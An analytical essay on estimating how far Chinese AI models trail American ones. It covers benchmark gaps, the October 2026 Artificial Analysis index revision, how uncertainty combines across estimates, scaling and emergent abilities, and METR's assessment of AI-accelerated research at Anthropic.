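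China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported on 9 October that, according to Bloomberg Intelligence, the gap had fallen to a record low of about 3%, from 15% early in the year and 9% in May. The article also gives a Stanford University figure of 2.7% for March, so the two institutions can't have been measuring the same thing. SPAR's *Close, But How Close?* (2026) found that the March gap ranged from 1.4% to 6.8%, depending on the method. Converting any of these percentages to months requires knowing how fast the leader's score on the same measure was rising.

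### The October 2026 revision of the Artificial Analysis index

On 23 October, Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth of 215 models in the Intelligence Index with 55 points, three behind the leader, according to Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro*. Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) replaced several of the tests, and the model's score fell to 46. The new leader, Claude Opus 5.5, had 58. Kimi's gap to the leader had grown from 3 points to 12, even though the model itself had not changed.

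The company had removed three tests, covering office work, scientific coding and reasoning over long documents. It added FrontierCode 2.0, in which models change a real software project's code and pass only if its maintainers would accept the change. It also added Terminal-Bench-Science, in which models carry out scientific research tasks, and replaced or revised three older tests. Tests with private questions or answers now made up 60% of the index, up from 45% in version 4.3.

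An obvious explanation is that Moonshot had tuned its model to public tests, so it did worse on the private ones. Multiplying each test's weight by the difference in scores is one way to check this. Kimi's FrontierCode score comes from 杨 (2026), *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*, and the other scores are from Artificial Analysis.

| Test | Weight | Claude Opus 5.5 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Points of the gap | Private? |
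|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench-Science | 15% | 59% | 34% | 3.8 | No |
| HLE-Diamond (expert questions) | 10% | 68% | 37% | 3.1 | No |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 15% | 46% | 25.5% | 3.1 | Yes |
| CritPt v2 (research physics) | 10% | 61% | 45% | 1.6 | Yes |
| The other five tests | 50% | | | about 0.5 | Mostly |

Two public tests account for more than half the gap. On the remaining half of the index, most of it private, the two models scored about the same. On one private test, which simulates weeks of office work, Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations* gives Kimi K3.1 Pro 1,672 points and Claude Fable 5.1 1,669, well within the margin of error. So memorised answers can't explain much of the fall.

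Difficulty and subject matter seem to explain it better. Kimi had the highest score of any model on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a public test of coding and computer use, but was far behind on Terminal-Bench-Science, which tests scientific research in a similar format. Moonshot may still have trained Kimi heavily for familiar kinds of task without having seen the questions. Terminal-Bench-Science was new to the index, so developers had less reason to train for it.

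*美国大模型为何再度领先？* (祁, 2026) reported that by early December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was twelfth with 47 points, while the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, had 65. The new tests were only partly responsible for this. Six American models were ahead of Kimi immediately after the revision, so it was already seventh at best, and American companies then released several stronger models. The gap grew by 15 points, 9 from the change of tests and 6 from later changes in the scores.

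祁 considers the revision reasonable because long coding and research tasks now matter more than answering questions. That is a good reason to judge current models by the new index, but the old and new scores still aren't comparable, so Raschka keeps the two versions separate. An analyst who joined them into one trend would wrongly conclude that China had fallen several months further behind in four days.

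Keeping the same tests doesn't solve the problem either. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, argue that every benchmark belongs to an era, so a single fixed set is misleading for comparisons over several years. Linking old and new tests through models scored on both, as Epoch AI does, is probably the best compromise.

### Uneven gaps and flattering scores

An average lag can hide large differences between kinds of work. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% on a high-school mathematics competition and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 97.1%. On PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite software in another programming language, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, Opus 4.8 scored 61% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Z.ai, the developer of GLM-5.2, had described the model's coding ability as between that of Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8.

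GLM-5.2 was also far behind on ExploitBench, a public test of breaking into software. Kimi K3 did better there, but TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* reports that it failed to run code of its choice in any of the 41 tasks. The strongest models in the comparison did so in 20 on average. A government worried about cyberattacks should therefore give results like these more weight than a general index.

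A forecast from June shows that relying on one index can mislead. Dborin (2026), in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, extended the trend in the Artificial Analysis index and found that the gap between open and closed models would disappear on that date. Raschka's figure for the same day was 93 days. Dborin had doubted the forecast from the start, because the average lag across 18 tests had stayed just under five months and much of the overall improvement had come from coding.

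Developers also tend to report higher scores for their models than independent evaluators do. In 194 comparisons, SPAR found an average gap of 5 percentage points, with no significant difference between American and Chinese companies. Using self-reported scores for both sides mostly cancels out the bias. Comparing a follower's self-reported scores with independent scores for the leader would make the lag look too short.

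Companies also choose which tests to publish. In Moonshot's results, Kimi K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 tests, but scaling01 points out that 24 of the 35 measured vision or agentic work, and none measured cyber or biological capabilities.

Even fair tests can give very different results depending on how long models are allowed to work on each answer. Opus 5.5 scored 35 on the revised Artificial Analysis index at its lowest effort setting and 58 at its highest, a gap almost twice its lead over Kimi K3. In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz notes that all of Kimi K3's results came from its maximum setting, where it typically used far more text per task than its American rivals. He guessed that Kimi K3 was six months behind overall, closer in post-training and further behind in pretraining.

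Release delays can also make a benchmark lag too short. In one case, Anthropic employees had access to Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before selected customers did. The public first got a model with a very similar estimated score, Fable 5, on 9 June, three and a half months after the first known internal use of Mythos Preview.

### A worked example

At the end of 2025, Epoch AI's index gave GPT-5.2 a score of 152.0, with an interval of 148.8 to 157.2, and DeepSeek-V3.2 a score of 144.6, with an interval of 141.0 to 147.2. The difference is 7.4 points. If the frontier gains 14 points a year, that is

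12 × 7.4 / 14 ≈ 6.4 months

To get the lower end of the range, the analyst combines the downward error in GPT-5.2's score (3.3 points) with the upward error in DeepSeek's (2.6 points). If the errors are independent, they combine to 4.2 points. For the upper end, the opposite errors are 5.1 and 3.6 points, which combine to 6.3. The gap is therefore between 3.3 and 13.7 points, or roughly 3 to 12 months.

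But the errors aren't independent, because Epoch AI estimates both scores in the same calculation. If it overestimates the difficulty of a test that both models took, both scores will be too high, and much of the error will cancel out of the difference. Epoch AI also sets the scale by fixing two models' scores, Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so neither has an interval.

If the errors were perfectly correlated, comparing the two low ends and then the two high ends would give lags of 6.7 and 8.6 months. The correct range is probably between this narrow one and the wide one, because some errors affect only one model, for example when it is unusually strong on a test that the other didn't take. Someone with the underlying data could estimate the range better by repeatedly drawing a random sample of the tests, recalculating the whole index and recording the gap each time.

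Neither range accounts for error in the rate of 14 points a year. Epoch AI's open-model figures for early 2026 show an average gap of 8 points and an average lag of four months, which implies that the frontier was gaining about 24 points a year. At that rate, 7.4 points corresponds to less than four months of progress.

Comparing release dates avoids the conversion. OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini on 16 April 2025, and both scored slightly higher than DeepSeek-V3.2, which came out 7.5 months later, on 1 December 2025. Counting from December 2024, when OpenAI announced o3, gives a lag of more than 11 months, but the version released in April may have been better than the one announced.

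A version of Alibaba's Qwen3 reached this level before DeepSeek-V3.2, scoring 145.3 in July 2025, only 100 days after o3's release. That shortens China's lag at this level from seven and a half months to a little over three. The two Chinese models' scores differ by less than a point, far less than the uncertainty in either score.

### When the lag and the input-based estimate disagree

Suppose an analyst calculates a lead ratio of 10 and assumes that frontier effective compute grows tenfold a year. The estimated lead is then 12 months, but the benchmark lag is only 6 months. At that growth rate, the six-month difference corresponds to a factor of about 3.2. The follower might have 3.2 times as much compute as the analyst thought, or algorithms 3.2 times as efficient, perhaps because it borrowed from the leader. The leader might also have a better model that it hasn't released, or the tests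 might miss the abilities in which it is furthest ahead. The disagreement shows that at least one assumption is wrong or that the two methods measured different things, but it isn't enough to identify the cause.

The growth rate could be the mistake as well. For a ratio R and a lag of m months, the growth factor that would make the two estimates agree is

g = R^(12/m)

With R = 10, a lag of six months requires g = 100, which is high but possible. A lag of three months, about what Raschka found in December, requires g = 10,000. No published estimate of chip growth and algorithmic progress comes close, so an error in the growth rate can't be the only problem, and the analyst can look for errors in the ratio or the tests.

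Sometimes the benchmark lag is longer than the lag estimated from inputs. If the inputs imply four months and the benchmarks show eight, the leader may have secret methods, or the follower may be using more of its chips to serve customers than the analyst assumed. The follower may also have finished its model months before releasing it.

Agreement between the estimate and the benchmark lag is weaker evidence than it looks, because errors can cancel. Secret American methods could plausibly add almost five months to the lead, and distillation might shorten it by about as much. An analyst who overlooked both could match the benchmark lag almost exactly but still badly misjudge how long the lead would last if Chinese developers lost access to American models.

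## Combining the uncertainties into one range

To combine the errors from all the steps, an analyst can write the lead ratio as a product, with one term for each way in which the two sides might differ:

R = chips × share of chips in the largest run × utilisation and number format × algorithmic efficiency × post-training

Each term is the leader's value divided by the follower's. The analyst gives each one a best guess and an error factor. For example, a best guess of 5 with an error factor of 2 means a 90% chance that the true value is between 2.5 and 10.

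### Five inputs and one range

All the inputs in this table are illustrative. The chip ratio has a fairly small error because outsiders can count chips reasonably well. For instance, Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPUs amount to almost 4 million H100 equivalents, with a range of 3.1 to 4.5 million. Relative efficiency has the largest error because developers keep their methods secret.

| Term | Best guess | Error factor (90%) | Logarithm of the error factor | Squared | Share of variance |
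|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | 5 | 1.5 | 0.41 | 0.16 | 7% |
| Share in the largest run | 1 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 20% |
| Utilisation and number format | 1 | 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.07 | 3% |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 2 | 3 | 1.10 | 1.21 | 50% |
| Post-training | 1 | 2 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 20% |
| Lead ratio | 10 | 4.7 | 1.55 | 2.40 | 100% |

The best guesses multiply to a lead ratio of 10. To combine their errors, the analyst squares the natural logarithm of each error factor, adds the squares to get 2.40, and takes the square root, which is 1.55. The combined error factor is e^1.55, or 4.7, so the lead ratio is between about 2 and 47.

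This rule appears in the standard guide to measurement uncertainty from JCGM (2008), a joint committee of international science and standards bodies. For a product, the rule is normally an approximation, but working in logarithms makes it exact.

The guide uses standard deviations, and dividing the half-width of a 90% range by 1.64 gives its standard deviation. The table omits this step because all its ranges are 90% ranges, so the 1.64 would cancel out. It wouldn't cancel if the ranges had different confidence levels. For example, Epoch AI's estimate of yearly efficiency gains has an 80% range of a factor of 5 either way. If the errors in the logarithm are normally distributed, the equivalent 90% range is a factor of about 8 either way.

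The last step is to convert the ratio to months. At g = 20,

lead = 12 × ln(10) / ln(20) ≈ 9.2 months

and the error is 12 × 1.55 / ln(20), or 6.2 months either way. The lead is therefore between about 3 and 15 months.

That range treats g as known. *METR time horizons*, a post on LessWrong, says that effective FLOP is growing about tenfold a year, but faster growth is quite possible after the acceleration of 2026. Suppose g could be from 10 to 60. The lowest ratio with the fastest growth gives a lead of about 2 months, and the highest ratio with the slowest growth gives about 20 months. Both combinations are unlikely because each requires two large errors at once. If g has a 90% chance of being between 10 and 60 and its error is independent of the others, the 90% range for the lead is about 3 to 16 months.

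### Which unknowns matter most

Squaring the errors gives the largest one most of the weight. Relative efficiency accounts for half the variance, and the chip count for only 7%. This table shows how much the range would narrow if the analyst learned more about one term and the best guess stayed the same:

| What the analyst learns | Lead in months (90% range) | Width |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 3.0–15.4 | 12.4 |
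| The exact utilisation and number format | 3.1–15.3 | 12.2 |
| The exact chip ratio | 3.2–15.2 | 12.0 |
| The exact shares in the largest runs | 3.7–14.8 | 11.1 |
| The exact effect of post-training | 3.7–14.8 | 11.1 |
| Relative efficiency to within a factor of 1.5 | 4.6–13.9 | 9.3 |

A better but still rough estimate of efficiency would narrow the range by three months, compared with less than half a month for a perfect chip count.

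ChinaTalk recommends that the American government require cloud companies to identify their customers, so that officials can tell how much computing power Chinese companies rent. The records might also show how many chips a Chinese developer had rented in a single cluster. That would be more useful than the total for estimating a lead, because it would help estimate the share of compute in the largest run, which accounts for 20% of the variance.

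Each input's share of the variance depends partly on the estimation method. Utilisation hardly matters in this example, but it is the most important input in ChinaTalk's other estimate of Chinese compute, which starts from the demand for AI. That estimate assumes 10 to 30% of China's chips are in use at any moment, and each percentage point changes the total by about 186,000 H100e. If the total is inversely proportional to utilisation, it would be 5.6 million H100e at 10% and 1.9 million at 30%.

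### How one discovery can halve the lead

Suppose the analyst learns that the follower has a secret method that makes its training three times as efficient as outsiders thought. The estimated lead ratio falls from 10 to 3.3, and the estimated lead falls from 9.2 months to 4.8, although neither side has trained a new model or bought a chip. If the error factors stay the same, the new range runs from 11 months ahead to more than a month behind.

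The original range allowed for this. A threefold error lowers relative efficiency from 2 to 0.67, the lower end of its 90% range. That range implies a one in twenty chance of an error at least this large against the leader, and the same chance of one in its favour.

News about chips usually has much less effect on the estimated lead. When American prosecutors accused Supermicro executives of a plot to sell $2.6 billion worth of Nvidia chips to China, ChinaTalk raised its median estimate of the computing power smuggled in 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e. That is a 30% increase in the smuggling estimate, but the added 72,000 H100e is less than 3% of China's total computing power. At g = 20, the revision would shorten the estimated lead by about three days.

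### Replacing the formula with a simulation

The simple method assumes that the errors are independent, follow a bell curve, and don't depend on the size of the runs. An analyst who doubts any of these assumptions can use a Monte Carlo simulation, for which JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008) is the official guidance. The computer draws a random value for every input from its range, calculates the lead, and repeats this many times. ChinaTalk's simulation of smuggling used 200,000 repetitions. Cutting off the lowest and highest 5% of the results leaves a 90% range.

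With the same assumptions, the simulation would give the same range of 3 to 15 months, but it lets the analyst change the assumptions one at a time.

### Errors with a common cause

Independent errors partly cancel, but errors with a common cause may not. JCGM gives the example of ten resistors calibrated against the same standard resistor, whose value is uncertain by 0.1 ohm. Connected in series, they have a combined uncertainty of 1 ohm, because all ten are wrong in the same direction by the same amount. Treating the errors as independent would give only 0.32 ohm.

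An analyst who knows little about China could underestimate Chinese chips, training runs and methods all at once. If all five errors in the example moved together, the combined error factor would be 23 instead of 4.7, and the range would run from 3 months behind to 22 months ahead.

Other errors offset each other, such as those in training compute and in an efficiency figure that the analyst has calculated from it. For two logarithmic errors a and b, the combined variance is

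a² + b² + 2rab

where r is the correlation, from −1 (always opposite) to 1 (always together). If the correlation between the run-share and efficiency errors is −0.5, the range narrows to between 4.1 and 14.4 months. At +0.5, it widens to between 2.1 and 16.3.

In a simulation, the analyst can make the common cause a separate input and draw it once per trial. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) does this in estimating how many chips smugglers brought into China. Its model splits 2025 into the periods before, during and after the American ban on Nvidia's H20. If each period had its own draw, high draws would often offset low ones, and the estimate for 2025 would look more certain than the one for 2024 merely because it had more parts. Epoch AI therefore applied one shared random adjustment to all three periods.

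The same thing can happen to any input. Suppose an analyst who knows relative efficiency to within a factor of 3 splits it into data, model design and software, each with an error factor of 1.44. Multiplying the three factors gives 3, but the rule for independent errors gives only 1.9, so the range narrows even though the analyst has learned nothing new.

Epoch AI's final range combines two estimates. One, based on chips leaving legitimate supply chains, has a range of 180,000 to 1.6 million H100 equivalents. The other, based on sales inside China, has a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million. Averaging random draws from the two gave a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million, narrower than either. But some of the same cases appear in the evidence for both, so the two estimates aren't fully independent and the final range is probably somewhat too narrow.

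When the direction of an error is known, JCGM advises correcting the best guess rather than widening the range. Anthropic revealed that outsiders had typically overestimated its training compute, so analysts should lower their estimates of the compute used in its runs and raise their estimates of its efficiency. That would fit Anthropic's view, reported by IT之家, that it trains more efficiently than its rivals, though Anthropic can't see their data either.

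### Large errors are more common than the bell curve implies

Even careful scientists underestimate their errors. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) collected 41,000 measurements of 3,200 quantities in medicine, physics and other fields, and compared the differences between pairs of measurements of the same quantity with their error bars. If the errors followed a bell curve, about 5% of pairs would differ by more than two standard deviations. The actual figure was 18% in medicine, 16% in particle physics, and 35% when different laboratories measured the same sample. Differences of more than five standard deviations should almost never happen, but they made up 12% of the laboratory comparisons.

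Some of these errors have causes that nobody had thought of. Bailey describes how physicists at a particle collider spent five years measuring the mass of the Z boson before realising that passing trains were affecting the results. Current leaking from an electric railway was flowing through the collider's vacuum pipe and changing its magnetic field.

For medical measurements, a range would have to extend 3.5 standard deviations either way, instead of 2, to contain 95% of the differences. With errors like that, the 95% range in the example would grow from between 2 and 17 months ahead to between 4 months behind and 22 ahead, and the chance that the follower is actually in front would rise from under 1% to about 6%. Estimates of an AI lead are probably no better than medical research in this respect, since outsiders can't inspect a rival's training run, whereas physicians can repeat a trial.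 A simulation can allow for such errors by drawing its inputs from a distribution with fatter tails, such as Student's t, which fitted Bailey's data best.

### Gains that depend on scale

The product also treats efficiency as independent of the size of the run. Ho and colleagues made the same assumption in their benchmark study because they had too little data to test it, though they suspected that algorithms might improve faster at 10^25 FLOP than at 10^21. Gundlach and colleagues replace the single efficiency figure with a function of the compute used, f(C). They estimate that a decade of progress could multiply efficiency by only about 20 in a run of 10^16 FLOP, but by thousands in one of about 10^22.

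In Davidson's invented example, a run three times as large got 1.33 times as much from the same algorithms. If that pattern continued, a run five times as large would get about 1.5 times as much. Adding this to the worked example lengthens the lead from 9.2 to 10.9 months, assuming the efficiency ratio of 2 doesn't already include it. The range also becomes slightly wider, at 4 to 18 months, because any error in the size of the runs now changes the efficiency term too. A simulation can handle this by calculating the efficiency in each trial from the run sizes drawn for that trial.

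### Counting post-training once

Post-training needs its own term if the efficiency figure comes from pretraining loss, which, as Kaplan notes, doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Just adding the extra FLOP to the compute term would understate the gain from post-training. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* estimates that the reasoning training for OpenAI's o1 probably took less than 10% as much compute as pretraining GPT-4o. At g = 20, a tenth more compute is equivalent to 12 days. But Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that moving to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in pretraining compute, or more than nine months at the same growth rate.

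If the efficiency figure comes from the scores of finished models, it already includes post-training, and a separate term would count it twice. In the example, the post-training ratio is 1, so removing it leaves the lead at 9.2 months and narrows the range to 3.7 to 14.8 months. If the leader had a twofold advantage in post-training, counting it twice would overstate the lead by 2.8 months. Running more trials would not correct this, because the mistake is in the formula.

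### A checklist for someone else's number

Most published leads are a single number or a short range. These questions help in judging one:

1. Which two developers or countries does it compare, and is it a present gap or a forecast?
2. Is it a gap in effective compute, in test scores or in release dates?
3. What growth factor did the analyst use to convert the ratio to months?
4. How much of each side's computing power does the analyst assume went into one run?
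5. Where does the efficiency ratio come from, and does it allow for secret methods on both sides?
6. Does the estimate count post-training exactly once?
7. If there is a range, what is the chance that the truth is inside it?
8. Could one mistake shift several inputs in the same direction?
9. Which single discovery would change the answer most, and by how many months?

The headline of *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (Ahmed, 2026) says that Chinese models may fall behind by "up to nine months". This gives only the top of a range, and it could describe a present gap or a future one.

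AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* answers more of these questions. It forecasts a lead of three to six months, gives the projected share of the world's compute for each side's largest project, and argues that methods leak too quickly for a big efficiency gap to last. But it doesn't give a growth factor, and its range describes a scenario without a stated probability. Combining the underlying ratio of 1.5 to 2 with the example's error factors and g = 20 would give a lead of about 2 months, with a range from 4 months behind to 8 months ahead, and a chance of more than one in four that the Chinese project was in front.

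## How effective compute turns into capability

A company with ten times its rival's effective compute should have better models, but nobody can tell from the ratio alone how much more those models can do. Some measures of performance improve by a similar amount with each tenfold increase in effective compute, while others barely change over a wide range of compute and then rise steeply. A tenfold lead can therefore mean that the two companies' models are almost equally useful, or that only the leader's model works.

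### What changes smoothly

Pretraining loss is the measure of capability that changes most regularly with effective compute. Under the scaling law L = L₀ + K / E^γ, each tenfold increase in effective compute E removes the same share of the loss above the floor L₀. If γ is 0.15, that share is 29%. A model that starts 0.40 above the floor gets to 0.28 after one tenfold increase and to 0.20 after another, so its loss falls by 0.12 the first time and by 0.08 the second.

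Capability indexes also tend to rise roughly in a line against the logarithm of compute, as Ho and colleagues assumed in their benchmark study. Epoch AI's scores for Meta's Llama models illustrate how rough this line is. Llama 2 gained 19 points between 7 and 70 billion parameters. Llama 3.1 gained 10 points between 8 and 70 billion, but less than 3 between 70 and 405 billion. If Meta trained each family's models on the same amount of data, those steps multiplied compute by about 10, 9 and 6, respectively. The largest model's score has an interval of 115 to 131, so measurement error may explain part of its small gain.

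The practical value of an index point also varies along the scale. Ten points at the bottom may separate nonsense from fluent text, while the same gain near the top may be the difference between assisting a researcher and replacing one.

METR's time horizon is easier to interpret. It is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. METR used to estimate that it doubled every seven months, or grew about 3.3-fold a year. *METR time horizons* puts the more recent pace at about tenfold a year, but forecasts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of compute spending. A steady yearly gain in index points can therefore correspond to a time horizon that multiplies each year.

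### Tasks with many steps

A simple example with invented numbers shows how steady improvement can look abrupt. Suppose that a model's chance of making an error at each step of a task halves whenever its effective compute grows tenfold, and that a single error ruins the task.

| Effective compute | Error per step | Success on 1 step | Success on 50 steps | Steps completed half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
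| 1 | 10% | 90% | 0.5% | 7 |
| 10 | 5% | 95% | 8% | 14 |
| 100 | 2.5% | 97.5% | 28% | 27 |
| 1,000 | 1.25% | 98.8% | 53% | 55 |
| 10,000 | 0.63% | 99.4% | 73% | 111 |

Rivals with a lead ratio of 10 are always one row apart. On the 50-step task, the leader's advantage starts at 7 percentage points, grows to 25, and then falls to 20. On a single step, it never exceeds 5 points. The last column doubles with every row, the pattern METR found in time horizons.

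A gap in success rates can matter more or less than it appears to, depending on what people need the model for. Suppose a task takes a person 60 minutes, and checking an AI's attempt takes 20. If the attempt fails, the person still has to do the task, so delegating saves time only if the AI succeeds more than a third of the time. With the success rates above, a model in the third row wastes about 3 minutes per task, while a model in the fourth saves 12. Customers would pay for the second model and have no use for the first, even though neither the error rate nor the compute changed unusually between them.

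Real agents can notice and fix some of their mistakes, so this model is too pessimistic and may also get the shape of the curve wrong. An agent that recovers from nearly every error could keep working almost indefinitely. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reports that forecasters disagree strongly about to what extent time horizons will grow faster than exponentially as effective compute increases, and that their assumptions about this can lead to vastly different predictions. Forecasters also don't know what time horizon an AI would need to replace a company's software engineers, or whether any finite one would be enough.

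### The dispute over emergent abilities

Researchers have argued about sudden gains since 2022, when a group at Google and other institutions described "emergent" abilities, which were present only in larger models. On tasks such as multi-digit arithmetic, scores stayed near zero or no better than guessing despite large increases in compute, then rose quickly. The group argued that nobody could have predicted these abilities by extrapolating from smaller models.

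A Stanford group replied in 2023 that many of the jumps came from the scoring. A test that gives credit only for an exactly correct answer treats a sum with one wrong digit like a sum with every digit wrong. When the group gave partial credit, much of the sudden improvement became gradual. In the 50-step task above, the pass rate likewise jumps while the error rate falls smoothly.

This reply explains many jumps, but the jumps still matter, because a program that is 95% correct is of little use to someone who needs it to work. Researchers at Tsinghua University and Zhipu AI found in 2024 that on some tasks, even under smoother scoring, models did no better than guessing until pretraining loss fell below a certain value. Ability can therefore jump while loss falls smoothly, so forecasting an ability from loss depends on whether anyone can tell in advance at what loss it will appear.

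### Loss levels and abilities

Pachocki tried to match abilities to loss in the November 2026 post that published OpenAI's figures. The log-perplexities below are from OpenAI's test on its own code, as *OpenAI 公开大模型 “困惑度” 内部数据，呼吁以该指标建立 AI 行业安全发展红线* (杨, 2026) summarised them:

| Log-perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | Effective step-by-step reasoning, which led to the o-series models |
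| Below 0.80 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and advanced mathematics |
| About 0.76 | Solutions to mathematical problems that had been open for years |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | Further transformative abilities, which nobody can yet test for |

In the first four rows, Pachocki matched losses to abilities that models had already shown. A model with a loss of about 0.76, for example, had started producing groundbreaking mathematics. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. Only the last row is a forecast, and it is hard to refute because it gives a loss without naming an ability.

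Post-training weakens the link further. GPT-4o and o3 have almost the same loss, yet o3 scores about 18 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Ivanov also found that among open-weight reasoning models with equal pretraining loss, scores on the index rose 52% as fast as those of the whole open-weight frontier (95% interval: 35 to 75%). If closed models behave the same way, progress would continue at about half its recent rate even if loss stopped falling.

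OpenAI's models with the lowest loss are also its newest, so they have had the most reinforcement learning and probably the best tools. The company could separate the effect of loss from these other factors by giving models with losses of 0.91 and 0.76 the same post-training and testing them on the same open problems. Without such a test, the figures support the claim that lower loss helps with hard mathematics, but not that 0.76 is a threshold. They are even weaker evidence about rival developers, who measure loss on different text.

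The significance of a drop in loss also depends on the floor, L₀. If L₀ were 0.60 on OpenAI's test, going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half of the loss that a better model could remove. If L₀ were 0.30, the same drop would remove about a sixth. 杨 reports Pachocki's point that nobody knows the floor, and that small decreases close to it may bring very large gains in intelligence.

Going from 0.76 to between 0.68 and 0.70 would take five to six months at OpenAI's pace since February 2026, but around three years at the pace before then. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), Pachocki thinks an avalanche of fundamental advances in pretraining could come as early as 2027, partly because AI has begun to contribute ideas for pretraining algorithms.

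### When AI speeds up AI research

That last possibility is a feedback loop. Better algorithms let the same chips run more AI researchers, or more capable ones, and those researchers look for better algorithms. Whether the loop speeds up or dies away depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find. Economists and forecasters summarise this with a number called r, which Davidson estimates as

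r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of research inputs

Put another way, r is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. After efficiency doubles, the AI researchers do twice as much work each month. The next doubling needs more work than the last one did, by a factor of 2^(1/r). So each doubling takes 2^(1/r) / 2 times as long as the one before. If the first takes three months, the following ones take:

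| r | Second doubling | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
| 1 | 3 months | 3 months | 3 months |
| 2 | 2.1 months | 1.5 months | 1.1 months |

At r = 1, the extra research exactly offsets the greater difficulty, and growth is exponential. Above 1, growth keeps accelerating even without more chips. At r = 2, any number of doublings would fit into about ten months, which is impossible. The loop would slow down when it ran short of compute for experiments or had few improvements left to find.

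Uncertainty about efficiency gains makes estimates of r uncertain too. If research inputs grow fourfold a year, about as fast as Anthropic's spending on compute, then twofold, tenfold and 50-fold annual efficiency gains give r values of 0.5, 1.7 and 2.8. Epoch AI's range for the efficiency rate therefore includes both a feedback loop that slows down and one that speeds up. Some of the measured gain also comes from algorithms that work better in larger runs. A company with a fixed supply of chips couldn't count on that part, though Davidson thinks the resulting error is small.

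### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence on whether this loop has started comes from METR, whose staff worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks until the end of October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the work. The team, equivalent to two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR accepted free use of Anthropic's models but no payment.

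METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but wouldn't be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. On Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, the speed-up was 1.9 times, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic's rivals tune their models more closely to the benchmarks.

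METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. But it found that AI on its own could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training.

Readers can't check much of this because Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence. It told METR that it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which an outsider would need to estimate r. Even the people who saw the material found several plausible interpretations for much of it. The conclusion may still be right, but accepting the 80% figure means relying more on METR's judgement than on published data.

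Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concludes from the public version of the assessment that if the figure is right, AI must be speeding up the researchers themselves by much more than a factor of two. Cotra is on METR's staff but did not work on the assessment.

1. Training compute grew no faster than before, so efficiency gains must account for all the extra progress. To double overall progress, efficiency has to improve two to three times as fast.
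2. Finding efficiency gains takes both labour and computation for experiments. If the two matter equally and only labour speeds up, its speed-up must be the square of the first figure, or four to nine times.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the speed-up needed today may be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold, which fits. But the square in the second step depends on an assumed formula, and people are poor judges of their own productivity. Kwa (2026), also of METR, instead used Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code a day as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa concluded that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output, though some colleagues disputed even that.

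*Grendel1209's Shortform* (Grendel1209, 2026) points out that, in OpenAI's own data, its researchers' use of coding tools and tokens has risen about 900% since July, while the number of experiments per researcher has almost levelled off. If experiments limit progress, faster coding may not speed it up much. The researchers might be running better experiments instead of more of them, but that would be hard to see in these data.

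### One speed-up at each company

If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic got the gains from reasoning training a year after OpenAI, those gains can explain Anthropic's acceleration without a feedback loop. The 2024 speed-up also appears in METR's time horizon, whose growth rate rose by 40% that October, according to Epoch AI. If agents had started a feedback loop on top of the gains from reasoning, some company should by now have doubled its rate of progress twice, but each has done so only once, at different dates.

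This explanation also fits METR's concession that factors other than AI probably influenced the acceleration in late 2025. The main disagreement is about why progress is still fast a year later, and METR's reasons for crediting AI are redacted. METR saw how Anthropic divided its compute between pretraining and reinforcement learning, so it could have spotted a late expansion of reasoning training. Its finding that total training compute didn't grow faster doesn't rule out such an expansion, because Anthropic could have moved compute from pretraining to reinforcement learning.

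A late but ordinary speed-up should produce a steeper straight line, while a feedback loop should produce an upward curve, but the data are too sparse to distinguish the two. dprkay redrew METR's graph and found that a single jump with the Mythos model, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, matched the points quite well. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) argues that a jump alone could explain the public models but not the unreleased ones.

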